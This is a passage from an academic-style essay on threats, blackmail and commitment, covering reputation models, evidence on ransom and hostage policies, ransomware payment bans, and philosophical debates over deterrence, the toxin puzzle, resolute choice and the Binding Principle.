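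Selten's family and this government both give in because they cannot bind themselves. The family has difficulty because it doesn't know whether the kidnapper will carry out his threat. The government has difficulty even if it is certain that he will, because it made its promise before it knew whose life would be at stake.

### Reputation in place of binding

A target who expects more threats may refuse this one to discourage the rest, though this may make less sense than it appears to. Selten illustrated the problem in 1978 with a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local trader decides whether to open a rival shop. If he stays out, the chain earns 5 there and he earns 1 elsewhere. If he enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

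In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The trader in the nineteenth town knows that a fight there could not affect the twentieth, so the chain has no reason to fight him either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain shares the market in all 20. Selten accepted the logic but said that, in the chain's place, he would still fight the early rivals, which seems the natural way to keep the others away. He called the conflict a paradox.

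Blackmail has the same structure. Suppose ten men each hold different letters of the woman's. They approach her one after another, each bound to publish if she refuses, and each knows how she answered the others. To make refusal plausible as a way to deter later demands, suppose also that she loses 15 from each exposure instead of 50. Refusing then leaves her 5 worse off than paying, and each demand she prevents saves her 10. She will still pay the last man, because there are no later demands to deter. Refusing the ninth therefore gains her nothing, so she pays him too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first man, so she pays all ten.

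In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this conclusion depends on everyone being certain about the target's motives. Suppose the men think there is a small chance p that she is someone who would never pay. Even if she isn't, she can now gain by refusing, because refusal makes the men think it more likely that she is.

The last man gets 9 if she pays and −5 if she refuses, so he writes unless he thinks the chance of refusal is at least 9 in 14, or about 64%. An ordinary woman would pay him, so for him the chance of refusal is p.

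With two men left and p below 64%, an ordinary woman cannot always refuse the first of them. If she did, the last man would learn nothing from her refusal and would write anyway. She cannot always pay either, because then he would conclude from a single refusal that she never pays, and she would do better to refuse, losing 5 to save 10. In equilibrium she refuses just often enough that, after a refusal, he thinks it 9/14 likely that she is the stubborn sort. The total chance of a refusal, whether she is stubborn or not, must therefore be p divided by 9/14. The earlier man stays silent if this total is at least 9/14, which requires p to be at least (9/14)², or about 41%.

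Each additional man multiplies the threshold by 9/14. With ten men still to come, a suspicion of about 1.2% is enough to deter the first of them. With a suspicion of 2% and a hundred men, the first 92 leave her alone before her reputation starts to fail.

A reputation for refusing can therefore deter threats much as binding would, at least where others can see how she responds and expect her to face many more threats. But if exposure is very damaging, a refusal must prevent many later demands to be worthwhile. With the original loss of 50, each refusal leaves her 40 worse off than paying, so it must prevent more than four. Reputation also gives her no reason to refuse a threat she knows is the last. If she refuses for the sake of her reputation, she accepts the causal argument and denies only that its fourth premise applies to her.

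Lapan and Sandler also analysed the loss of reputation from conceding, using a version of their model with several periods. Governments may also share a reputation. Detotto and colleagues report that Patrick Brandt and Todd Sandler, in an earlier study, estimated that each concession to kidnappers led to two or three more abductions, and argued that one government's concession makes other governments' refusals less believable. Some of the harm caused when a government or family pays may therefore fall on others.

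### What concessions did to later kidnappings

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the largest statistical claim for refusing. It applies a Poisson changepoint model, which treats the number of kidnappings as random variation around an average rate and estimates when that rate shifted, to groups of countries that make concessions more or less often. It estimates that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more in 1978–2013.

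Jenkins gives the figures behind the grouping, which show how often hostage-takers obtained concessions.

| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries whose governments reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

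These figures include concessions by anyone, including third governments. Before 2001, hostage-takers won concessions more often for Americans than for citizens of the ten countries that supposedly paid, even though the United States had declared its policy in 1973. Jenkins suggests that this may reflect other governments' concessions and the secret arms deals of the 1980s. In the Lapan–Sandler model, a hostage-taker cares about the actual chance of a concession, and American declarations were a poor guide to that chance for nearly thirty years.

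Brandt and colleagues estimate that concessions raised the median rate of kidnappings by 80% for European Union citizens after 2006 and by 72% for citizens of the ten paying countries after 2008. Eight of those ten countries were in the European Union, so the two groups overlap. Brandt and colleagues also conclude that the United States and Britain avoided an 87% increase in their median rate by holding firm, but that increase is the model's estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Jenkins cites anecdotal evidence that al Qaeda kidnappers took a number of the post-2001 hostages in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons. If so, kidnappings and ransoms could have risen together without one causing all of the rise in the other. Terrorists who negotiated successfully in a given year were probably also more successful at recruiting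 and holding territory that year.

Jenkins himself found little sign that refusing deters kidnappers. He began studying the question for RAND in the early 1970s, when the State Department asked for help with hostage cases, and later advised on private negotiations that ended in ransoms. He counted 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland record of attacks. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with one year's data missing) and 48 in the 2000s, which suggests no clear response to the policy. Americans were kidnapped most often, followed by Britons (149 cases), the French (143) and Germans (108), though France and Germany reportedly paid ransoms.

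These raw counts are weak evidence against deterrence. The United States has about five times the population of France and had two and a half times as many cases, but a fair comparison would require knowing how many people of each nationality were in Colombia or Iraq at the time. The perpetrators of 118 of the American cases are unknown, and Jenkins thinks most of these were criminal gangs after cash. Such gangs don't care whether a government or an employer pays. Two other studies he reviews also found no link between a country's policy and how often kidnappers took its citizens. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point concluded that jihadist groups mostly took whoever was within reach.

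The same research does show that refusing can endanger people already held hostage. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. A 2017 study by the think tank New America, covering 1,185 Western hostages of terrorists, militants and pirates, found that eight in ten European Union hostages of jihadist groups went free, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Jihadists' hatred of the United States may explain part of the difference, as Jenkins says, though they were hostile to France too and released French hostages much more often. This makes it hard to dismiss the premise that refusing is worse than paying, at least for the hostage.

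All this evidence concerns a policy that left the American government free to pay. President Nixon stated the policy at a press conference in March 1973, after the Black September group had seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. The terrorists heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian within hours. The commitment came too late to prevent that threat, and later administrations could break it, though doing so caused a scandal in the 1980s. Families and companies could also pay. American officials warned at least two families with relatives in Syria that they might face prosecution, but President Obama confirmed in 2015 that the government would not prosecute. So even a perfect count of kidnappings would test a policy that made concessions somewhat rarer and more embarrassing, and could not show what would happen if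 concessions were impossible.

Jenkins thinks the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it, though he admits the evidence is not firm. After guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador to Brazil in 1969, the Brazilian government released 15 prisoners to free him. It later released 40 for the German ambassador, kidnapped in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, kidnapped that December. In Argentina the government refused, and the guerrillas turned to companies, whose payments rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Kidnappings declined by the mid-1970s in Brazil, in Argentina and in Uruguay, where the government had also refused. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means.

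### Freezing a family's money

Italy tried to stop ransom payments by freezing the assets of victims' families. A family with frozen accounts cannot simply change its mind and pay, so the freeze looks more like Schelling's trustees than a president's declaration. Detotto and colleagues say that the authorities could already impose a freeze at their discretion before a 1991 law made it mandatory and restricted ransom insurance. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study centred on the Calabrian mafia, instead describes the freeze as an option that the law introduced. Families still found ways round it.

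Some kept the kidnapping from the police, while others had friends or business contacts raise the money. Kidnappers adapted too, settling quickly before the authorities could act. In an "express" kidnapping, they might take the victim to a cash machine and finish within hours. The freeze made payment slower and harder, but not impossible.

Detotto and colleagues measured the effect in 134 Sardinian kidnappings from 1960 to 2010 in which the victim survived. Captivity lasted 57 days on average and 325 at most. In their main analysis, the law made no significant difference to how long kidnappings lasted. But captivities had been getting longer for decades, and when they allowed for that trend, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day. The later cases fell into two clusters, one ending almost at once and the other lasting around 200 days, which fits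 the idea that families either paid before the freeze or took months to find the money afterwards.

Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, so a few unusual kidnappings could produce this pattern. The statistical test for express kidnappings adds little, because the effect it reports is practically zero and has a standard error some seventy times larger, despite being marked as significant. The data also leave out 28 kidnappings in which the victim died, as well as any that families never reported. Leaving out the deaths matters a great deal, because victims may die when their families cannot pay. *Ransom Kidnapping*, a 2019 overview, concludes that limiting families' ability to pay makes the crime less frequent, but warns of unintended effects on deaths and on how long captivity lasts.

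Kidnapping for ransom nearly disappeared from Italy, but Barbieri and Mete's counts make it doubtful that the law was the main cause. Italy had 511 cases in 1974–1984, an average of 46 a year, and 102 in 1985–1994, about ten a year. Most of that second period came before the law took effect. Barbieri and Mete treat the freeze as one influence among several, including the profits of the drug trade, the conduct of the police, and politicians' growing fear of what voters would think if victims died. The freeze may have helped to end a crime that was already in decline.

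### Banning ransomware payments

The British government plans to ban some victims of ransomware from paying ransoms. It consulted on the plan in January 2025 and confirmed on 22 July that it would go ahead (Leiu, 2025, *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector*). The ban would cover operators of critical national infrastructure and all public-sector bodies, including the National Health Service, local councils and schools. The government said that nearly three-quarters of respondents to the consultation supported the idea. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that government departments are already under such a ban.

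The ban would come with two other measures. Businesses outside the ban would have to tell the government before paying a ransom, so that officials could offer help or warn them if the payment would be illegal, and victims would have to report attacks. Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (February 2026) still described all three measures as proposals, so there is no record yet of how the wider ban affects attacks.

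For businesses outside the ban, the duty to notify adds some delay and scrutiny but leaves them free to pay. Whether the ban deters a hospital or a council from paying depends on the penalty and the chance of being caught. If a week without its systems would cost a hospital more than the expected penalty, paying is still cheaper, and the ban works like the woman's contract, which took 30 from her without stopping her from paying. The ban should still be harder for a public body to evade than the Italian freeze was for families, because a council has auditors and its officers have little to gain personally by breaking the law. The families had a strong reason to evade the freeze because a relative was being held captive.

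Even a ban that nobody broke might not protect the organisations it covers. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues assume that criminals infect as many machines as they can, and they note that most strains set the same ransom for every victim. An attacker who works this way learns whom he has hit only afterwards, if at all, so the ban wouldn't stop him from hitting a council, which would then lose its files. The ban would reduce his takings, but he would continue as long as enough other victims paid to cover his costs. It could be more effective against an attacker who picks his victims by name, since he can look up who is forbidden to pay. He might then attack a company instead, much as the Argentine guerrillas did.

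## Whether it is rational to carry out what it was rational to commit to

A trust or a ban on paying limits what a target can do. A woman who has neither can still decide, before any letter arrives, never to pay a blackmailer. Suppose the blackmailer can tell whether she means it and, if she does, leaves her alone unless he makes a mistake. Suppose also that a device would make him publish if she refused. If the chance of a mistake is 5%, she loses 2.5 on average, because each mistake would lose her 50. If she had not made the decision, he would certainly write and she would pay 10, so the decision is worth making.

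If he makes the mistake and the letter arrives, her money will still be in her account, and refusing would cost her 40 more than paying. Her earlier decision gives her a reason to refuse only if something like the following "bridging principle" is true: if it is rational to adopt a disposition or a plan, it is rational to act on it. Anyone who accepts this principle denies that she should simply choose the act that leaves her best off, given what is already settled. Rejecting it allows one to say that she was right to make the decision but would be wrong to keep to it. But if she can see this in advance, it is hard to understand how she could have made the decision sincerely.

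### Intending to retaliate for no good reason

Philosophers first argued about the principle in connection with nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot safely bluff, because its rival would probably find out through spies or leaks. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would punish the guilty leaders but also kill millions of innocent people and perhaps endanger the human race.

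Kavka called this a special deterrent situation and defined it by four conditions:

1. The defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust offence only by intending to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do no more than roughly as much as the offence.
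4. If the offence occurred, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

He thought that few real situations meet these conditions, since bluffing usually has a good chance of working.

Kavka assumes only that when vast harm and serious injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, so long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate passes this test, because it will very likely prevent the attack, in which case nobody retaliates. So the defender is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the common view that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka explains the exception by arguing that an intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention affects what other people do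 and, if it works, is never carried out.

He then argued that a rational and good person could not form this intention. She knows that she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If she did not treat them as conclusive, she would not be good, and if she did but were still disposed to retaliate, she would not be rational. She could pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counted that only as trying to form the intention. To intend something rationally, a person must be disposed to do it because of the reasons she sees for doing it, and she sees that the reasons are against retaliating.

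To do what is right, she therefore has to corrupt herself, perhaps by entering a re-education programme that she hopes will make her prefer retribution to innocent lives. Strategists had discussed handing retaliation to a vengeful agent or an automatic machine, and Kavka pointed out that a person's future self can serve the same purpose. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had objected that nobody can be justified in sacrificing her moral integrity, because a justified act would preserve it. Kavka replied that a person can lose her virtue without doing anything wrong, by deliberately starting a process that will make her worse later.

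The woman with the letters faces a similar difficulty, though only her own interests are at stake. She has a strong reason to intend to refuse, since the intention would probably keep the man away. But she knows that once he had written, she would have stronger reason to pay than to refuse. If Kavka is right, she cannot form the intention just by deciding to refuse. She might acquire it through training, but she would then have different priorities when she answered the letter.

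### A million dollars for an intention

Deterrence involves another party, a conditional plan and a risk of disaster. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, removed all three. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you may change your mind once you have been paid.

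If your plan at midnight is to collect the million and then not drink, you do not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this. You might instead resolve to drink, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the time you would drink, the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change which. You can see tonight that tomorrow afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.

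The billionaire's contract rules out the natural solution, which is to bind yourself to drink. You can't arrange that, if you fail to drink, all your assets go to the political party you like least or a hired killer murders you. The contract also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Nor can you persuade yourself that drinking somehow earns the money, because either nobody has taken the offer before or past winners drank less often than losers.

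Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under our control. If intending were giving yourself an order, you could watch the clock and give the order at midnight. He thought an intention was a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, so our reasons constrain what we can intend much as our evidence constrains what we can believe. Mele observes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that most discussions of the puzzle concern what it is rational to intend, although the puzzle also raises questions about what intending is.

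The puzzle bears on the blackmail case. If Kavka is right, a target without a commitment device cannot simply resolve to refuse, at least while she remains rational and knows what she will have reason to do. The bridging principle would allow her to, because it holds that if an intention was worth forming, that is itself a reason to carry it out. She could then foresee having a reason to refuse and form the intention on that basis.

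### Gauthier's defence and Lewis's reply

The best-known defence of the principle is *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), by David Gauthier. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) describes Gauthier's target as the central dogma that it is always rational to maximise one's expected utility. Gauthier argued that an act against the agent's interests can still be rational if intending it served her interests. Intending to retaliate may serve them by deterring an attack, so it may be rational to retaliate if the attack comes anyway.

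*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) revisits this view ten years later and explains how such an agent would deliberate. Before making a threat, she weighs what she would gain if it succeeded and lose if it failed by the probability of each, and compares the result with what she would get without the threat. If the threat fails, she asks whether it was rational to make it in the circumstances as she then knew them, rather than repeating the calculation with the new facts. If it was rational, she carries it out. She may drop the plan if circumstances have turned out very different from those she envisaged, or if she concludes that she had no good reason to adopt it. The threat's failure alone doesn't count as such a change, since she allowed for it from the start.

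An agent who reasons this way would refuse to pay the blackmailer. She knew there was a 5% chance that he would write anyway, and she judged the plan worthwhile even with that risk. But the blackmailer can reason the same way. If he believes there is more than about a 36% chance that she will pay, he can expect to gain by writing with a sincere intention to publish if she refuses. If she then refuses, it would be rational for him to publish, even though he would lose 4. He would no longer need a deposit or an agent with irrevocable orders. So the principle strengthens threats as well as refusals, and if both parties follow it, both may carry out plans that hurt them.

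There are broadly three ways to respond to the paradox of deterrence. The philosopher Anthony Kenny concluded that it is wrong to form the intention to retaliate, while Gauthier concluded that it is right to carry it out. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Kavka and Kenny had been writing mainly about morality, and Gauthier about whether an act serves the agent's ends. Lewis thought this difference didn't matter when the ends are good and urgent enough, since it would then be morally wrong to pursue them irrationally.

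Gauthier argued that someone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied that forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. He found it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one.

Lewis's reply rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't by itself explain how a rational agent forms the intention, which was the difficulty Kavka raised. Lewis noted in a footnote that implanting an intention seems to require implanting a desire to carry it out. He argued that acting on the intention would then be rational only in the minimal sense that it satisfies this desire. If the new desire conflicts with the rest of what the agent wants, satisfying it does not serve her desires as a whole. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon raises a stricter possibility,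 that no genuinely rational agent could have senseless revenge among her ends.

MacIntosh defends Gauthier's conclusion in a different way. In the abstract on PhilArchive, he calls the step from a rational intention to a rational act incoherent. He argues that an act is rational if it best satisfies preferences that it was in the agent's interest to adopt. On this view, a woman who had come to hate paying blackmailers more than she feared exposure could rationally refuse, because refusing would now satisfy her preferences. If she had merely decided to refuse and still feared exposure more, she would not have this reason. The question becomes one about self-modification, because it is now about whether her new preferences should count rather than whether she should stick to a plan.

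Lewis also doubted that the paradox applied to nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander would know little about what had survived, which weapons the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. He could never know that retaliation would achieve only vengeance. He could therefore intend to retaliate if and only if retaliating would be right, and that intention would be frightening enough to deter an enemy. A target who doubts that the blackmailer will publish may likewise have an ordinary reason to refuse. She needs the bridging principle only when she is sure that refusing will be worse than giving in.

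### Parfit's robber and his island

The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked the principle with cases in which a useful disposition leads to an act that seems plainly irrational. One of them, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is titled "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The police are on their way but will not arrive in time. Even if the man opens the safe, the robber might kill the whole family to get rid of the witnesses. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short while. He soon tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee.

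Parfit thought it was clearly rational for the man to take the drug, and equally clear that what he did under its influence was irrational. If Parfit was right, an act can be irrational even though it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. This refutes the bridging principle if the principle covers every disposition. The example is less effective against a version limited to plans, because the drugged man isn't following a plan and has temporarily lost the ability to make one.

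Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) relied on dispositions too. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the greatest practically attainable benefit, and that it is then rational to act on that disposition. Parfit returned to this kind of argument in "Bombs and Coconuts" (2001), with a case in which the agent can still think clearly.

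Parfit considered a case in which two men share an island and each can see how the other is disposed to act. The first becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that would kill them both, and he uses it to make the second man work for him. The second man escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who refuses to give in to threats whatever the consequences. The first man sees this and has no further reason to threaten him. But one day the first man forgets, and threatens to blow up the island unless he is given a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows that the first man will do it if he refuses. Parfit held that it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer, but that it would be irrational to refuse the coconut and die.

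This is very close to the case of the woman's letter. In both, the disposition was worth having, the threatener makes a mistake, and the target knows that refusing will be worse. A defender of the principle can point out that a man who would have given up the coconut could never have escaped, since his companion would have seen that he could still be forced. Parfit can agree that this made it rational to acquire the disposition, but he denies that its past usefulness gives the man a reason to die now. The example is more persuasive than the robbery because the islander understands his choice and isn't deranged. But it relies on a strong intuition about a very lopsided choice, and people may feel less sure about refusing when it means losing 50 instead of 10.

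### Why Gauthier treated promises differently

Gauthier responded to an objector who he said might be Parfit. The objector holds that an act is rational only if it makes the agent's life go best from that point on, and that it may therefore be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier conceded that this view is consistent, but asked why anyone should accept a theory under which a person who reasons perfectly can expect to do worse than someone who reasons differently. He preferred to judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on the agent's life, including the acts they make possible as well as those they lead to.

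He illustrated this with a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and both would gain by harvesting together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help once he has received it. If he reasons only from future consequences, he won't return it. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so each harvests alone. The first farmer could get the help by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he would return it, but he can give a sincere assurance only if he expects to have sufficient reason to keep his word.

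Gauthier applied the same reasoning to the toxin and concluded that you should drink it. He imagined spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If that were the only way to convince the donor, the money would be worth the discomfort. Gauthier thought it must then be rational to make up your mind to drink and avoid the unpleasant night. An opponent will agree that making up your mind is the better method, if you can manage it, but deny that this gives you any reason to drink once you have the money.

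In 1984 Gauthier defended acting on both threats and assurances, but in 1994 he gave up his defence of acting on threats because he noticed a difference in what an agent learns when the time comes to act. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer's assurance has worked as he hoped. Even after he returns the help, he will be better off than if he had given no assurance. A threatener whose threat has failed has learned that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked beforehand, and carrying it out would make her still worse off.

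Gauthier proposed a test for whether an agent should keep a commitment. She should compare how well she expects her life to go if she does the best thing compatible with the commitment, and how well she expects it would have gone if she had never made it. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, she should keep it. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best among the acts now open to her.

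| Case | If the agent keeps to the commitment | If there had been no commitment | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning help with the harvest | Both farmers gain from harvesting together | Each harvests alone | Return the help |
| Drinking the toxin | A million dollars and a day's illness | No money and no illness | Drink it |
| Letting a shared lane decay after a failed threat | Nobody maintains the lane | The agent maintains it alone | Maintain it |

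In the last case, the agent's neighbour wants to stop helping to maintain the lane they share, because he knows she will need to do the work anyway. She threatens to let the lane decay if he stops. If he stops regardless, carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than maintaining the lane alone, as she would have done without the threat.

Whether it is rational to carry out a commitment depends on how it compares with having made no commitment, not with the best commitment the agent could have made. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that its owner would have sold for $50. If the item is worth $100 to the buyer, he should still pay after learning that he could have had it for less, even if nobody could make him. Nobody would deal with a buyer who felt free to break any offer he later thought too generous.

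### A refusal that has failed to deter

Gauthier did not work through the case of a blackmailer's target, but we can infer how his test applies to her. She resolved to refuse, and the blackmailer has written to her anyway. If she keeps to her plan, she loses 50. If she had never made it, he would still have written and she would have paid, losing 10. Keeping to the plan leaves her 40 worse off than never having made it, so the plan has proved foolish and she should pay. Gauthier's revised theory therefore agrees with causal decision theory (CDT) in this case, although it also implies that she should drink the toxin, which causal theorists reject.

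If she knows this beforehand, she can't sincerely resolve to refuse. The man can tell, so he writes, and she loses 10 for certain instead of an average of 2.5. Gauthier accepted limits of this kind. In another example, a farmer has an 80% chance of gaining from mutual help and a 20% chance of regretting it. Mutual help is worth 6.4 to him on average, compared with 5 if he gets no help. But his neighbour will help only if he promises to return the help whatever happens, and he can't make that promise because he knows he would have no reason to keep it if he were unlucky. Gauthier concluded that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that an agent does best from every point in time.

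This is a serious concession, because Gauthier's theory began with the objection that ordinary reasoning defeats itself. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes Gauthier's standard as choosing the theory that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. By that standard, the earlier view, on which the woman refuses, seems better for her before any letter comes, and the revised view seems better once one has come. Gauthier needs a reason to favor the later perspective when deterrence has failed but not in the toxin case, where you could also do better by dropping the plan. His reason is that the person who drinks the toxin has still gained from the whole course of action, while the woman who refuses has lost. But she might reply that she took a good gamble and accepted the chance of losing when she took it.

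The test also applies to the blackmailer. Suppose he has no device and she refuses. Publishing would leave him with −5, compared with 0 if he had never written, so he should not publish. If she knows that he reasons this way, his threat doesn't frighten her. Gauthier suggested that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people. In the blackmail case this holds only until the blackmailer finds a device, because the test applies to his choices and not to an agent who already has irrevocable orders to publish.

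The answer changes again if the woman's refusal belongs to a general policy. Gauthier allowed an agent to count all the benefits of a policy, including those already received, when deciding whether to carry it out after it has failed in one case. Suppose six men each hold a different letter, and each would have written to her and collected 10 if she were willing to pay. Her policy of refusing deters five of them. The sixth writes by mistake, and no others will follow. Refusing him costs her 50, but without the policy she would have paid 60 in total, so by Gauthier's test she should refuse.

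Here the theory differs sharply from an argument about reputation. Under CDT, a refusal is justified only if its effects on later threats make up for the loss, and this refusal has no such effects. She will keep the benefit of the five silences whatever she does now, so paying the sixth man would leave her with a total loss of 10 instead of 50. Gauthier answers that a woman who planned to reason like this at the end could not have sincerely adopted the policy. That may explain why she needed to reason differently at the start, but it is less clear why benefits she cannot lose should count in favour of losing another 40.

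Gauthier also ruled out what he called apocalyptic threats, which, if they failed, would do the agent more harm than the whole policy does good. A similar limit applies to refusals. If the woman lost 500 from exposure instead of 50, her policy would have to spare her at least 49 other demands before she should carry it out. Parfit's islander would probably fail this test, since no amount of freedom he had already enjoyed is likely to outweigh his death. This suggests that the revised theory lets him hand over the coconut, as Parfit thought he should.

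### Resolute and sophisticated choosers

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the economist and philosopher Edward McClennen approached the same problem through choices made in sequence. He distinguished two kinds of planner. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do at each later point and considers only plans she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, even when she would otherwise prefer not to.

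Before any letter arrives, the sophisticated woman predicts that she will pay if the man writes. She therefore rejects the plan of refusing and considers whether she can afford a trust that would take the choice away. If a trust cost 3 and was sure to keep him away, she would buy it to avoid paying him 10. If she can't get one, she waits for the letter and pays. The resolute woman adopts the plan of refusing and doesn't need the trust. If the man knows this, he usually leaves her alone, and she also saves the 3 that the trust would have cost. If he writes anyway and is sure to publish, she refuses and loses 50.

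McClennen defended resolute choice largely by arguing that it brings better results. In the blackmail case it does so on average, provided the blackmailer can recognise resolve and seldom makes mistakes. A critic can accept this and still argue, as Lewis did, that the results show it was good to become resolute, not that it is right to refuse once the letter has arrived.

A resolute chooser also needs to have made a plan. A woman who had never thought about blackmail would have no plan to follow when the letter came, so she would choose the best plan from then on and pay. Under the philosopher Christopher Meacham's rule, by contrast, she should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, and under functional decision theory (FDT) she can refuse even if she never planned to.

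Whether resolve is itself a power to bind depends on what counts as binding. Resolve is not a precommitment in the strict sense, because the resolute woman can still pay, at the same price as before, and would lose less by paying than by refusing. But if her decision reliably settles what she will do, and the man can see this, it affects him exactly as a trust would. A sophisticated chooser might then say that her resolve is itself a binding device, which would make her less useful as an example of someone who refuses *without* the power to bind herself. Brams and Kilgour similarly consider Gauthier's calculations about deterrence sensible only when precommitments ensure that the threats will be carried out.

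Resolve also comes in degrees, and a moderate amount can be worse than none. With the original payoffs, the man is deterred from writing only if he thinks she is at least 64% likely to refuse. Suppose she tries to be resolute but has only an even chance of refusing. He can expect to gain 2 by writing, so he writes, and her average loss is 30. If she had planned to pay from the start, she would have lost only 10. A sophisticated chooser who knows this about herself has good reason not to rely on willpower, whatever she thinks of the bridging principle.

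## Whether lacking the power to bind excuses a decision theory

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who has neither a trust nor a steady resolve pays the blackmailer 10, and critics count the loss against the theory. Its defenders can reply that the theory gave her good advice and that she lost only because she had no way to bind herself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) gives the best-known version of this reply, using a case about an apple rather than a threat.

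### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. He halves the wait before each new offer, so he finishes in two minutes. Eve can take any finite number safely, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave Eden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns values to these outcomes. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the second is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on. The whole apple is therefore worth 1, and losing Eden is worth −10.

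Taking the first piece gains Eve 1/2 whether she takes infinitely many of the others, and so loses Eden, or only finitely many, and so keeps it. So she should take it, provided that taking it has no bearing on her later choices. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and 0.999 if she had stopped after ten. She can work all this out before the first offer.

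If Eve could bind herself, she could commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Merely planning to stop there wouldn't help, because after a million pieces she would see that taking one more would still leave her better off. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she cannot bind herself or influence her later choices, rationality requires her to take every piece.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding for Eve whether to take one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take piece 37, and the others should reason the same way. Eve loses Eden although none of them has made a mistake. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) might refuse piece 37 if he thought the other advisers were like him, since his refusal would be evidence that they would refuse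 too. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal theorists, reject that reasoning. They also deny that a series of choices can be irrational when each choice is rational. In their view, people like Eve are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

This verdict creates a problem for money-pump arguments, a common way to show that someone's preferences are irrational. These arguments describe a series of trades that the person would accept one by one and that would leave her with a sure loss. Eve also accepts a series of attractive offers and ends up with a sure loss, though nothing seems wrong with her preferences. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) considers several solutions, including binding, and concludes that if they fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

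### The Binding Principle

Meacham drew a general rule from this defence and says that those who gave the defence confirmed the rule in correspondence. The rule, called the Binding Principle, is that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Binding here means having extra options, such as setting up a trust, and not willpower. A strong-willed follower of CDT would plan to do only what CDT recommends and so would end up no better off.

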